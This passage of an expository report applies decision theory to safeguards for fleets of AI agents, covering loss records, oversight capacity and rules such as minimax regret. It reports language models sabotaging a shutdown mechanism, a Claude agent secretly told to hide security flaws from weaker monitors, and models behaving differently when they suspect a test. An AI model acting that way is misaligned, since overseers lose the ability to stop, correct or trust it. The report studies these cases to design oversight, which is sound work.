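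Growiec and Prettner arrive at much higher figures. With logarithmic utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption forever to avoid a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This doesn't contradict Jones, because their risk is ten times higher and they calculate what complete safety would be worth. They don't model how much safety the money could buy, so their result supports spending on safety only if the spending works.

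Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with the initial risk drawn evenly from between 0% and 2% and similarly wide ranges for most of the other inputs. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about a third. Each simulation finds the best spending for someone who already knows its inputs, but a government has to choose one amount without knowing them, so the 8.1% average isn't necessarily the best amount to spend.

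## Can past failures predict future ones?

The newsvendor rule requires a probability distribution of need, and Scarf's cautious version requires at least its mean and spread. In practice, a firm estimates these from its own records, which can be too short, leave out the days that matter, or describe agents the firm no longer uses.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has taken n actions without a failure. If each action fails independently with probability p, the chance of this record is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 actions without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%. For an action that could wipe a $1 million database, the filter rule gave a blocking threshold of one in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below this threshold would take about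 300,000 actions without a failure.

Those actions also have to be independent, and an agent's actions often aren't. The evaluation organisation METR runs each AI model six times on every task in its test suite. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that would take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs of one task therefore provide much less information than one run each of six tasks. If a firm has recorded 10,000 actions without a failure, but they come from only 100 tasks and the actions within a task tend to succeed or fail together, the upper bound on the failure rate may be nearer 3% than 0.03%.

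Review capacity has the same problem. When a missed review costs $19,990 and an idle slot costs $10, the best capacity is one that demand exceeds on only one day in 2,000, or about once in five and a half years. A record that long has a 37% chance of containing no such day, and a one-year record has an 83% chance. Extrapolating from a bell curve fitted to ordinary days gives a capacity of 166, while a Pareto distribution with the same mean gives 2,236. A year of ordinary days gives the firm little evidence about which curve is right for such rare days. At $190 per missed review the problem mostly disappears, because demand exceeds the best capacity on about 18 days a year.

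### What the record leaves out

If engineers see that the reviewers are busy, they may stop sending them borderline actions. The number of reviews logged that day then equals the number of review slots. Statisticians call this a censored observation, because the firm knows only that at least that many reviews were needed.

An example from Kumar and Mouchtaki, rescaled here to reviews, shows how much correcting for full queues can change an estimate of need. Over five days, with a different capacity each day, a firm records 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 reviews, and the queue was full on the days with 30 and 70. If the firm treats these counts as the true need, the median is 50. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which statisticians developed for medical survival data, first gives each day a weight of one fifth. It then shares the weight of each full day among the days with higher counts, because the true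 need on a full day must have been higher than the count. The day with 90 reviews ends up with 8/15 of the weight, so the median becomes 90.

Kumar and Mouchtaki calculate each method's regret, the cost of its choice minus the cost of the best one, under the least favourable distribution of need. For a critical ratio of 0.8 and past capacity at 70% of the highest possible need, a firm that assumes need equalled capacity on full days can do worse as its record grows, because those biased days outweigh the few complete ones. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids this problem but stops improving after a few tens of days. A few days of ample capacity help a lot. In this setting, 95 ordinary days and five ample ones gave about the same guarantee as 100 days with capacity at 90%. With 50 days of data, five of them ample, their new method came within about 5% of the best guarantee possible from 50 complete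 days.

"Ample" here means enough for the highest possible need, which the method assumes is known. For a fleet of agents that takes 1,000 actions a day, a complete observation means reviewing all 1,000. That is a lot of work, but the firm can do it whenever its reviewers have time, because the agents' logs are still available. A shop usually has no such record of the customers who found the shelf empty and left.

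Blocked actions are harder to account for than full queues. A full queue at least gives a minimum for the need, which Kaplan–Meier requires, but when a filter blocks an action, nobody learns how much harm it would have done, if any. Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful actions and the firm records two losses in a year. Without the filter it would have had about 20, so the low count doesn't show that the agents are safe enough to run without it. The firm could estimate the missing losses by replaying a random sample of blocked actions in a sandbox or asking experts to judge them.

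### When to throw old data away

A long and complete record can still mislead if need no longer behaves as it did. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Restart*, give a method for deciding when this has happened. Each day, the algorithm looks at all the data since its last restart and works out the share of days at or below each level of need. It does the same for a recent stretch of days. If the two shares differ by too much at any level, it discards everything and starts again. Otherwise it sets capacity from all the data since the last restart. "Too much" means more than

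2√(L/n) + 2√(L/m), with L = ln(2T²/δ),

where n is the number of days since the restart, m is the number of days in the recent stretch, T is the length of the whole period, and δ is the accepted chance of error.

A low threshold would discard good data because of ordinary noise, and a high one would keep stale data. The paper's threshold is so high that, with T at 1,000 days and δ at 5%, no change could ever trigger it, even if the need jumped from always below 100 to always above 100. One of the paper's case studies covers only 800 days, so Chen and colleagues presumably used a lower threshold there. They tested six methods on daily counts of New York emergency patients with flu-like illness and on daily US COVID-19 tests, and theirs had the lowest cost on both.

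Their theory also shows what a firm has to assume about the changes. If need can change arbitrarily from one day to the next, no method can keep the average regret from persisting. Chen and colleagues therefore limit either the number of changes, S, or the total amount by which the distribution shifts. The algorithm doesn't have to know these limits in advance, but its performance depends on them. Over T days, total regret grows roughly as √(ST), which makes the average per day proportional to

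√(S/T),

and they prove that no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor. So a firm whose workload changes every 60 days should expect about twice the daily regret of one whose workload changes every 240 days. As long as the changes keep coming at that pace, collecting data for longer doesn't bring the regret down.

The theory also assumes that need has an upper limit and that one day's need is independent of the next. The second assumption fails when a faulty update causes a bad week.

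Discarding old data also makes the sample-size problem worse. Chen and colleagues used a critical ratio of 0.7 in their main tests, following studies of hospital staffing. At that ratio, demand exceeds the best capacity on about nine days a month, so starting over with fresh data does little harm. For the firm that loses $19,990 per missed review, 60 days of data since a model change have only a 3% chance of including one such day. The firm can either rely on this short record or use a longer one that includes agents running the previous model.

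Chen and colleagues' second version, for censored data, handles this rather well. After each restart it sets capacity at the highest possible level, where it can observe the whole need, then rules out levels that prove too high. A firm that has just changed its AI model could do the same, starting with more review than it expects to need and cutting back as evidence comes in.

### How fast the agents change

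METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks an AI model can handle. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, however long the model itself takes. METR (2026) reports that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Trout and colleagues, in their mid-2026 report for insurers, put the doubling time at about four months and conclude that risk models based on past losses will always lag behind.

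Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives four months. It covers METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The update's full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure", referring to the same capabilities. METR had already warned that its earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. At the start of the year, it had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and was using estimates for the rest.

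The pace of AI progress may be changing. A METR investigation of Anthropic, described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work. Naam cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict.

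The disagreement matters less for loss records than for forecasts of AI. A year-old record describes agents whose horizon was an eighth of today's if horizons double every four months, and less than a third if they double every seven. The five and a half years a firm needs to see an event that happens one day in 2,000 would span about 16 doublings at the faster pace and nine at the slower. If Naam is right, old records stay useful for somewhat longer, but a firm that replaces its model a few times a year still has to start a new record each time.

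Insurers use a growth factor to adjust old loss records for inflation, but growth in AI time horizons can't yet be used the same way, because nobody has established how the difficulty a time horizon measures translates into danger. Agents that can finish longer jobs may make fewer mistakes per job while firms trust them with more access. Progress is also uneven across types of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. A loss record from coding work could therefore go out of date much faster than one from work that depends on judgment.

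### Models that suspect a test

Testing a new model before using it would avoid having to wait for a record of its failures, but the results predict its behavior in use only if it behaves the same way in the test. A model that can distinguish a test from real use might behave differently in each.

A model can suspect a test and behave no differently, so suspicion alone doesn't show that a good result is wrong, but it can leave fewer runs to use as evidence. Suppose a model never fails in 1,000 runs but voices suspicion in 900 of them. If suspicion makes no difference to its behavior, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If it might make a difference, only the other 100 runs are good evidence of how the model behaves when it isn't suspicious, and the bound is about 3%. Even those 100 runs may be unusual, since something about them made the model less suspicious, or the model may have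 had suspicions that it didn't voice. Making the test harder to recognize would help much more than running the same test another 10,000 times.

### Predicting the next year from the last

Testing can partly establish how far to trust a record. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) tests an unusually large one, a public log of purchasing at a multinational company, with 251,734 orders and about 1.6 million steps, such as recording an invoice or changing a price. Pal and Bhattacharya sorted the orders chronologically, built a simulated agent from the first 80%, and tested it on the last 20%.

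At each step, the agent does whatever people most often did next in the same situation. It hands the step to a person if the log contains fewer than 50 examples of the situation, if the value at stake is too high, or if the next step is too unpredictable. Pal and Bhattacharya measure unpredictability by entropy in bits, where two bits is the uncertainty of a choice among four equally likely options.

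An order counts as safely completed if every step either went to a person or matched the log.

| Entropy limit | Correct steps, predicted | Correct steps, actual | Orders safely completed, predicted | Orders safely completed, actual | Steps sent to a person, per order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 bits | 72.1% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 67.5% | 63.7% | 40.4% | 49.6% | 2.26 |
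| 2.25 bits | 65.4% | 61.5% | 35.4% | 45.2% | 1.90 |

Across all the limits tested, predicted and actual accuracy on single steps differed by an average of 3.4 percentage points. That is quite close, though the predictions in the table are all too high. The predictions for whole orders are too low, by up to ten points. The formula multiplies the chances for single steps as if they were independent, but an order that has gone routinely so far usually continues that way.

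The table can also be used to weigh the losses from setting the limit too high against those from setting it too low, as in the newsvendor problem. Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.25 bits avoids 1.12 human interventions per order but reduces safe completions by 10.4 percentage points. That is worthwhile if a botched order is less than about 11 times as bad as an intervention.

The close match is evidence about a process that changes little and is carried out by the same kinds of people and software. The log contains no actions by AI agents, and "correct" means only that the agent chose the step people had taken. A real agent could choose a better step, or one nobody had taken before, and the log can't show what would have happened next. Even a log this large had gaps. When Pal and Bhattacharya distinguished situations by item type, amount of money and whether a person or a program was acting,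 about 12.5% of steps were of a kind with fewer than 1,000 examples. Even 1,000 examples without a failure only lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.3%.

### Adjusting caution after each loss

A firm can also give up predicting and react. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a system in which an AI agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Weaker AI models score each action, and the system adds up how far their scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback. It then picks the action with the highest

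usefulness − λ × difference from the fallback,

where λ is the level of caution. After each action, the system updates λ by adding

η × (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets how fast caution changes. With a target of 5% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions cancel out one harmful one, which is how the rate settles near one in 20.

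In their main experiment, Overman and Bayati had a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent write three patches for each of 300 real software issues. Half the time, on average, they secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the patches without knowing what to look for. The fallback was the patch the agent had spent the least effort on.

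| Target for flawed patches | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system met its targets without assuming that the future resembles the past. In another test, the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through. The rate stayed within about two points of the target, while a system based on majority votes overshot it badly. The mathematical guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses.

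But the method can meet a target that is poorly chosen. At 5%, the system solved seven more issues than the fallback alone but let through 15 patches with deliberate security flaws, a trade few firms would want. Firms still have to choose α based on the costs of the two kinds of error, and the method doesn't help them estimate those costs.

Instead of a stationary history, the method needs prompt, accurate knowledge of losses and a fallback that never does harm. Overman and Bayati show that bounded delays and random errors that average out do little damage in the long run. Systematic error is worse. If the firm notices only half of the harmful actions, the system will relax its safeguards until the true rate of harmful actions is about twice the target. This could happen with hidden security flaws, which a firm might not notice for months.

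Overman and Bayati also warn that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The guarantee allows the average rate of harm to exceed the target by

(G/η + 1)/(number of actions),

where G is how far caution starts below the level at which the system always picks the fallback. If G is 3 and η is 0.3, this excess is 11 percentage points after 100 actions and about 0.1 after 10,000. For a target of one in 100,000, it remains larger than the target itself until the system has taken 1.1 million actions. The system also learns from a loss only after suffering it, which is acceptable for a bad patch but not for a wiped customer database.

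### Substitutes for a loss history

Much of the difficulty comes from waiting for real losses, but a firm can also get data from tests. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use the results of performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data", much as cyber insurers use simulated attacks on a customer's systems. They point out that insurers were pricing nuclear power risk accurately by the 1970s with very little loss data. Tests also suit a fast-changing technology because a firm can repeat them on each new model before relying on it, or during a staged release.

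The firm can test its safeguard with seeded errors. It slips harmless versions of known harmful actions into the stream that its reviewers or filters check, and counts how many get through. If it plants 200 and the reviewers miss ten, the miss rate is 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 9%. The test might take a week. If one real action in 1,000 were harmful, the firm would need about 200,000 real actions to find 200 harmful ones. Seeding also gets around the missing data on blocked actions, because the firm knows that every planted action was harmful whether or not anyone stopped it. The hidden flaws in Overman and Bayati's experiment were seeded errors, and without them no one could have checked whether the system met its targets.

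The result applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Human reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted cases, and an AI reviewer that suspects it is being tested could be more careful than usual.

Near-misses, such as a dangerous action that a checkpoint stopped in time, show how often trouble starts. Suppose a firm has 200 near-misses and two losses in a quarter. If near-misses occur independently, the firm can estimate their underlying rate to within about 14%. The two losses are compatible with any average from about 0.2 to 7 a quarter. If the firm tightens its agents' access and near-misses fall to 100, it has good evidence of an improvement, whereas a fall from two losses to one would be almost no evidence of one. Trout and colleagues want a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents, modelled on NASA's for aviation, which would also let firms learn from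 each other's reports.

Near-misses predict losses well only if the share of them that turns into losses stays about the same. A new model might make far fewer careless slips and still be just as likely to cause a disaster. Better monitoring can also raise the count of near-misses while the agents become safer. The firm can check whether monitoring has improved by deliberately inserting errors in the same quarter, since a better monitor should catch a larger share of those too.

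Expected loss is the rate of dangerous actions times the share that the safeguards miss times the average damage from a miss. A firm can use near-misses and seeded errors to get usable estimates of the rate and the share within weeks of a model change. It learns little from them about the average damage, because a deletion planted in a sandbox destroys nothing, and when a reviewer stops a deletion, the firm doesn't find out what the customer's data was worth.

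## Which decision rules work without trusted probabilities?

Even with good test data, a firm may lack a trustworthy estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. The newsvendor and cost-loss rules both require one. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that don't, but these often lead to different choices, and each has a serious drawback.

In this invented example, a firm is choosing how to guard against damage from its fleet of AI agents next year. It considers three kinds of year, which differ in what the agents would do if nothing stopped them. The safeguards reduce the damage but don't always prevent it. Withholding the agents costs $8 million in lost business in every kind of year. Amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

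| | Quiet year | Moderate failure | Catastrophe | Expected cost | Worst cost | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 0 | 2,000 | 50,000 | 600 | 50,000 | 42,000 |
| Filter | 100 | 500 | 20,000 | 319 | 20,000 | 12,000 |
| Filter plus review | 600 | 700 | 12,000 | 719 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Withholding | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The expected costs assume a 94% chance of a quiet year, 5% of a moderate failure and 1% of a catastrophe. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the best option for that kind of year. In a year with a catastrophe, withholding the agents is best, so the regret of the filter is 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000. In a quiet year, using no safeguard is best, so the regret of withholding the agents is 8,000.

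The filter has the lowest expected cost, withholding has the lowest worst-case cost, and filter plus review has the lowest worst-case regret. No option is best in every kind of year, which is normal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a statistician's remark that problems where one option is always best are "rare and uninteresting".

### How exact must the probability be?

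Before giving up on probabilities, the firm can check how much its choice depends on them. If the chance of a moderate failure stays at 5% and the chance of a catastrophe is p, the filter costs an average of 120 + 19,900p thousand dollars, and filter plus review costs 605 + 11,400p. The two are equal when p is 485/8,500, or about 5.7%. Repeating the calculation for the other options shows which is cheapest at each value of p.

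| Chance of a catastrophe | Lowest expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.07% | No safeguard |
| 0.07% to 5.7% | Filter |
| 5.7% to 65% | Filter plus review |
| Above 65% | Withholding |

If one engineer puts the chance at 0.2% and another at 3%, they disagree by a factor of 15, but both should still choose the filter. If their estimates are 2% and 10%, they at least know they need to settle whether the chance is above the break-even between the filter and filter plus review. That break-even hardly depends on the chance of a moderate failure, falling only to 5.2% when that chance rises from 5% to 20%.

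The costs matter much more. If a catastrophe with only a filter in place would cost $40 million instead of $20 million, the break-even probability falls from 5.7% to 1.7%. This method therefore doesn't require an exact probability, but it does require a reasonable estimate of the damage.

### Preparing for the worst

The statistician Abraham Wald favoured choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule economists call maximin because it maximises the minimum payoff. Manski's *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice* says Wald thought the rule reasonable when the probabilities don't exist or the person deciding doesn't know them. Under this rule, the firm in the example would choose withholding, which limits its loss to $8 million.

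The guarantee can cost far more than it is worth. Withholding would remain the choice even if the chance of a catastrophe were one in a billion, or if withholding cost $11.9 million every year, because the next-lowest worst-case cost is $12 million. Leonard Savage called the rule "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951 and complained that it can make evidence irrelevant.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) prove a version of that complaint in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. They consider a government that is deciding whether to adopt a policy and has data only from other countries. Even unlimited data of this kind might not settle whether the policy would help at home. In that case, a government that follows maximin keeps the status quo regardless of the data. A firm with long records of an old AI model and none of its replacement is in a similar position.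 If it follows maximin, it stays with the old model as long as it can't rule out that the new one is worse.

Maximin doesn't always favour more protection. If a firm has no safeguard and is considering one that might backfire, maximin can favour going without it.

### Least regret

Savage's alternative was minimax regret. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have been in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Withholding loses its advantage under this rule because it would waste $8 million in a quiet year. The rule favors filter plus review, whose regret is never more than $4 million.

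*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) suggests thinking of worst-case regret as the most a policymaker could owe if they had to compensate people for a wrong decision. Manski, who has done much to revive the minimax-regret rule, values it because its choices stay close to the best one in every state and because it treats states more evenly than maximin does. The rule also accounts for the size of losses. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) contrasts it with the convention in medical trials of allowing a 5% chance of a false positive and a 10–20% chance of a false negative, however much harm each error does.

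But adding an option that the firm rejects can change its choice among the others, as the statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954. Suppose a broker offers the firm an insurance policy for $10 million a year that covers every loss and refunds $7 million of the premium after a catastrophe. In a quiet year the policy costs $10 million more than no safeguard, so its worst regret is $10 million and the firm turns it down. The offer still reduces the lowest possible cost in a catastrophe from $8 million to $3 million. This raises the worst regret of filter plus review from $4 million to $9 million, while the worst regret of withholding stays at $8 million. Withholding now has the smallest worst regret, so the firm switches to it from filter plus review.

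The option that minimax regret recommends can depend on which other options are on the list, including ones the firm would never take. This is a weakness if the person who draws up the list also has a favourite. A firm can partly guard against it by repeating the calculation without those options. If the answer changes, minimax regret shouldn't settle the matter on its own.

Another drawback is that a far-fetched catastrophe counts as much as a likely one. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) propose giving each state a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously to take it as a possibility, and multiplying the regrets in that state by the weight. Unlike probabilities, the weights needn't add up to 1, so the firm can change one weight without changing the others. If quiet years and moderate failures have a weight of 1, filter plus review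 remains the choice until the weight on a catastrophe falls below 0.05, at which point the filter alone is better.

Dominitz and Manski tried the same weighting with maximin, but it could go badly wrong. For example, a state with a weight of zero could still affect the choice. The weighted regret rule doesn't have this problem, but it is unclear where a firm would get the weights. They plan to find out whether real decision makers can supply them.

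### A range of probabilities

Often people can't agree on a probability but can agree on a range. For this case, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 calculating each option's expected cost under every probability in the range and choosing the option whose highest expected cost is lowest. This rule fits the answers people commonly give to Ellsberg's urn problem. If the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything, the worst case for a bet on either red or black is that the urn has no balls of that color, so the urn with known odds is better for both bets.

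Suppose the firm thinks the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 10%. At 10%, the expected cost is $2.11 million for the filter, about $1.75 million for filter plus review, and more for the other two options. The choice under this rule is therefore filter plus review. The rule is less extreme than maximin, which gives the answer for a firm that can't rule out any probability.

The main objection is that only the pessimistic end of the range affects the choice. Raising the upper end from 5% to 6% would switch the choice from the filter to filter plus review, but raising the lower end from 0.1% to any value up to 5% would change nothing. People who disagree about the right probability will probably disagree about the upper end too.

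Regret can also be applied to a range, and here it gives a different answer. If the chance is 10%, the filter costs about $365,000 more than the best option. If the chance is 0.1%, filter plus review costs about $477,000 more than the best option. The filter therefore has the lower worst regret. Dominitz and Manski show why with the example of a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. With two options like these, the minimax-regret choice depends on whether the midpoint of the range is above or below the break-even probability. The firm's midpoint is 5.05%, just below the break-even of 5.7%, so the rule favors the filter.

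The firm might also split the fleet, adding review for 43% of the agents and using only the filter for the rest. Its worst regret then falls to about $207,000, provided that both the costs and the risk are proportional to the number of agents. Montiel Olea and colleagues found that when the data are inconclusive enough, every minimax-regret rule recommends a split or a random choice for some results. Infinitely many such rules exist, and they can give different recommendations for the same data. The paper identifies the rule that splits least often, which would suit an organisation that can't easily run two systems.

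A firm can use different decision rules for different uncertainties. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 model structures. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each structure but uses minimax regret across the structures, because experts disagree about how probable each one is. The firm could likewise average over its daily workload, for which it has records, and use minimax regret for catastrophes.

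### Good enough, or safe first

In info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the firm first sets a level of performance it would accept. It then works out how wrong its best estimate could be before each option falls short of that level, and chooses the option that tolerates the largest error. The table shows the highest chance of a catastrophe at which each option stays within a given expected cost.

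| Acceptable expected cost | No safeguard | Filter | Filter plus review | Withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 1.8% | 4.4% | 3.5% | never within it |
| $2 million | 3.8% | 9.4% | 12.2% | never within it |
| $8 million | 15.8% | 39.6% | 64.9% | always within it |

A firm should choose the filter if it can accept an expected cost of $1 million, add review if it can accept $2 million, and withhold the agents if it can accept $8 million. The firm buys more protection when it is willing to lose more, because strong protection has a high certain cost that a tight limit rules out.

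The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has objected that info-gap measures errors outward from a best estimate, although people use it when they don't trust that estimate. In this example, the starting point of 1% doesn't matter because only one number is uncertain and only higher values do damage. With several uncertain numbers, a poor starting point could make an option look robust even though it fails near the true values.

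Safety-first rules put avoiding disaster ahead of everything else. The economist A. D. Roy proposed one in 1952 that minimises the chance of a loss beyond some disastrous level. Suppose the firm would go bankrupt after losing more than $15 million. A catastrophe would then bankrupt it if it used no safeguard or only a filter, but not if it used filter plus review or withheld the agents. Filter plus review is the cheaper of the two safe options, so the firm would choose it. If the limit were $10 million, the firm would have to withhold the agents, and if it were $25 million, the filter would be enough. Because the choice depends on the limit, the limit should be based on a real financial constraint, such as the firm's reserves.

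These rules are called lexical because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Their flaw is that the first criterion always takes priority, however small the difference. With a limit of $10 million, the firm would give up more than $7 million a year to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of crossing it. In practice an organisation would allow some small chance of disaster, and AI developers' risk thresholds can work this way.

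Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose building lexical priorities into the AI agent itself. They cite experiments in which language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. An agent that maximises expected utility will do this whenever the task is worth more than the penalty for evading shutdown. If the penalty is 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 points is enough. Because a valuable enough task can outweigh any finite penalty, they give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so the agent considers the task only when choosing among actions that comply with the instruction.

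The idea suits shutdown better than it suits a firm's choice of safeguards. An agent can usually comply with an instruction to shut down, but a firm that deploys agents rarely has an option with no risk of disaster. If every option has some risk, the firm has to choose the least risky one, however small the difference in risk and whatever the cost.

### Is a probability always implied?

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities, object to all these rules because they think a firm that declines to state a probability is still using one without examining it. They rely on Savage's theory, in which a rational person's choices always fit some set of probabilities.

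The break-even figures show what the firm would have to believe to justify withholding the agents on expected cost. If the chance of a moderate failure is 5%, the chance of a catastrophe must be above 65%. A board that finds 65% ridiculous should reconsider withholding them or admit that the table understates its losses, as it might if a $12 million loss could bankrupt the company. The same argument applies to minimax regret. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) finds that a planner who uses minimax regret to choose between a known policy and an uncertain one acts like a Bayesian who expects the midpoint of the uncertain policy's possible results.

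But a firm can act as if it held a belief without holding it. Ellsberg's urns showed that people's choices may fit no single set of probabilities, and the insurance offer in the earlier example makes this true of a firm that minimises regret. Before the offer, the firm chooses filter plus review, which fits a chance of catastrophe between 5.7% and 65%. After the offer, it switches to withholding, which fits no chance at all. Withholding beats filter plus review only if the chance is above 65%, and the rejected insurance would then have a lower expected cost than either. A Bayesian would call the switch irrational, while a defender of minimax regret would say that the firm's choices never expressed a belief about the chance.

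Even someone who rejects the Bayesian view can use the implied probability as a check. It takes a minute to calculate and reveals choices that no one involved would defend.

### The precautionary principle

In public debates about uncertain dangers, people more often refer to the precautionary principle, which has over 20 definitions. Kaivanto ranks three by strength. Under the weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, the 1998 Wingspread Statement, doesn't mention cost and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strictest version forbids the activity until there is scientific proof that the damage will not occur.

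In the example, the weak version only stops the firm from using uncertainty as an excuse for having no safeguard. It allows any of the three other options that is worth its cost. The strictest version requires the firm to withhold the agent, since nobody can prove that an agent will never cause a catastrophe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. If a hospital is considering an AI agent to check prescriptions, the strictest version of the precautionary principle forbids using it because it might introduce a fatal error. But the principle also forbids going without the agent, because a tired pharmacist might miss a fatal error and the hospital can't prove otherwise. Applied consistently, the principle rules out every option. It seems to give guidance only because people notice the risks of the new technology and overlook the risks of doing without it.

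The objection defeats the strictest version of the precautionary principle but barely affects the weak one, which already requires measures to be cost-effective. Sunstein also accepted special precautions against catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, as long as people take the downsides of those precautions into account. Kaivanto makes a related point about the innovation principle, which industry groups in Europe have promoted as a counterweight. In its extreme form, it allows any technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. The extreme versions of the two principles each treat one kind of loss as beyond comparison with any other, so they can't be balanced against each other. The weak versions both require counting all the losses from wrongly allowing something and from wrongly blocking it.

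Dominitz and Manski turn the precautionary idea into a calculation. They are concerned with surprises, such as a kind of year that the firm didn't put in its table. Suppose the firm is choosing only between filter plus review and withholding. In the three listed kinds of year, the worst regrets are $4 million for filter plus review and $7.4 million for withholding, so filter plus review is better. Now suppose an unforeseen failure could make it up to $100 million worse than withholding. With the weights described earlier, and full weight on a quiet year, the firm should withhold the agents if

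weight of an unforeseen failure × $100 million ≥ $7.4 million,

which means a weight of at least 7.4%. (Weighted expected cost gives no clear answer at such weights if the surprise might also turn out to do no harm.)

The firm still has to say how bad a surprise could be. If it says $1 billion instead of $100 million, a weight of 0.74% is enough. Choosing a cap for a heavy-tailed loss poses the same difficulty. The calculation at least shows what someone calling for precaution would have to believe.

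### Delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, apply one of these rules to an AI whose goals are unknown. In their medical example, a treatment is worth +1 for each patient it helps and −1 for each patient it harms, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The system's designer knows what share of each age group would benefit, but not which patients. An AI with more data could tell them apart. It will choose the patients who would benefit if it is aligned, and the patients who would be harmed if it is misaligned.

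The designer has no probability for misalignment and scores each arrangement by a formula that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951:

η × worst-case payoff + (1 − η) × best-case payoff,

where η is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses caution. At η = 1 this is maximin. In the firm's table, the formula favours filter plus review for any η between about 6% and 65%.

As a safeguard, the designer can either fix how many patients in each group receive the treatment, which is easy to audit, or limit how much the AI's data can reveal about who would benefit.

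Suppose 800 of 1,800 patients aged 18 to 39 would benefit from treatment, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of η = 5/8 and the best case a weight of 3/8. If the AI has unrestricted data and must treat 800 patients, the best case is +800 and the worst is −800. The score is 5/8 × (−800) + 3/8 × 800 = −200, so it would be better to treat nobody.

Now suppose the designer restricts the data so that at least a third of any group of patients the AI can single out would benefit, and has the AI treat 300 patients. In the best case, all 300 benefit. In the worst case, 100 benefit and 200 are harmed, for a total of −100. The score is 5/8 × (−100) + 3/8 × 300 = +50. Fudenberg and Liang show that no other arrangement scores higher for this designer.

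A limit on the number of treatments can't by itself improve the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. With unrestricted data, every unit of gain in the best case adds a unit of loss in the worst case, so a lower limit reduces both equally. Restricting the data raises the ratio from 1:1 to 3:1.

The best restriction also withholds only one kind of data. Most patients in this group would not benefit from treatment, so the sensible default is to leave them untreated, and an aligned AI is useful for finding the exceptions. The AI should therefore have data that can identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not data that can identify patients who are certain to be harmed, which would be more useful to a misaligned AI. In a group where most patients would benefit, the default is to treat, so the AI should have the data that can identify certain harm and not the data that can identify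 certain benefit.

The formulas also determine when a designer should stop relying on the AI for each group.

| Age group | Share who would benefit | Stop relying on the AI when η reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 90% |
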